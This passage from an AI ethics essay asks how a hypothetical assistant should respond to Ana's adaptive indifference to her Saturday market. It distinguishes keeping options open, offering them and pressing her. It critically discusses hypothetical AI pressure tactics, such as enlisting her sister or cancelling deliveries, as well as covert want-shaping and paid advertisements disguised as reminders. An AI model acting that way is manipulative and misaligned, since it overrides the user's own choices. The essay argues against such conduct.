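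The choice may not matter at all for a single polite question. If each question mildly irritates Ana for ten seconds, 52 of them add up to less than nine minutes of irritation, and years of Saturdays at the market are surely worth more than that. But if the assistant had to ask every week for a year to get the same response, the thresholds would be 52 times higher, at roughly 670 and 2,700 questions. Even a single question may insult someone who has already explained why she stays in.

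### Keeping open, offering and pressing

The assistant can do three things about the market, and they need different justifications. It can keep the option open by making sure Ana could go if she chose, for instance by reporting faults in the lift. It can offer the option by telling her she could go and asking whether she wants to, in a way that makes it easy to say no. It can press her to go by making it harder to stay in, whether by asking repeatedly, enlisting her sister or cancelling the vegetable delivery.

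Keeping the option open demands nothing of Ana, so the assistant can do it without knowing what she wants. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum as writing that when people have opportunities they may or may not use, "the choice is theirs". Critics of paternalism can easily accept this approach because it overrules nobody.

Khader and Barnes can accept an offer too, on conditions. Khader wants institutions to talk with people whose preferences may be adaptive, and Barnes wants outsiders to believe what people say about their own lives. An assistant satisfies both if it asks Ana with an open mind and treats her answer as information about her life, not as a symptom. Her old love of the market is a good reason to ask, but not a reason to reject her answer.

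Pressing is much harder to justify. London and Heidari describe a rare acceptable case in which two friends are talking on an underground platform. One wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly boards a downtown train, and the other drags him off. This is justified because the second friend knows what the first would choose, the first is unaware of a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and the tug does him little harm. Ana's assistant has plenty of time to tell her that the lift works. If she knows this and stays in anyway, she isn't making that kind of mistake.

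The best evidence for pressing people to reconsider what they say they want comes from the closure of the London psychiatric hospitals. Many patients who had wanted to stay were later glad to be out, but some were not, and nobody could tell in advance who would be.

Ana could also ask the assistant to pressure her. London and Heidari describe someone who, before going out drinking, installs software to stop himself from sending messages while drunk. If Ana tells the assistant to nag her for a month whatever she says, the nagging serves something she wants, though she should still be able to call it off.

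Booking Ana a taxi for ten o'clock on Saturday, which she can cancel, is a borderline case. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) roughly defines a nudge as something that changes what people do without changing the choices open to them, and the booking fits that definition. But Ana would have to cancel the taxi to stay in. Judging by what happened when companies enrolled employees in pension plans automatically, many people would take the taxi whether or not they wanted to go. The paper recommends that AI systems ask questions instead of steering. The assistant could ask Ana what she used to like about Saturdays and leave the booking to her.

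### Is the assistant shaping her wants too?

If invitations revive Ana's love of the market, the assistant has produced that want, much as the broken lift produced her indifference. A critic could say that it has merely replaced one outside influence with another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that satisfying an AI-induced preference is not the same as the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment, which a person endorses on reflection and can revise.

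One reply is that silence also shapes wants, because an assistant that never mentions the market helps keep her indifferent to it. This means the assistant can't be neutral, but it doesn't follow that it should favour her old want.

A better reply looks at how the influence works. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. Colburn's test of covert influence helps here. The assistant can say, "You used to love the market, and you stopped going when the lift broke. Would you like to try it again?" If Ana goes, she knows why she was invited, whereas the sour-grapes effect worked only because she didn't notice it. She can give up the market again after three Saturdays, and the assistant should then stop asking.

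Openness isn't a complete safeguard, because the assistant chooses which of Ana's old wants to mention. Carroll and colleagues point out that the commercial pressures on companies building AI systems often conflict with users' well-being. If the stallholders paid for Ana's assistant, it could present any advertisement as a reminder of something she used to want. Her grandson could check whether its suggestions ever include free things she used to enjoy, such as sitting by the river.
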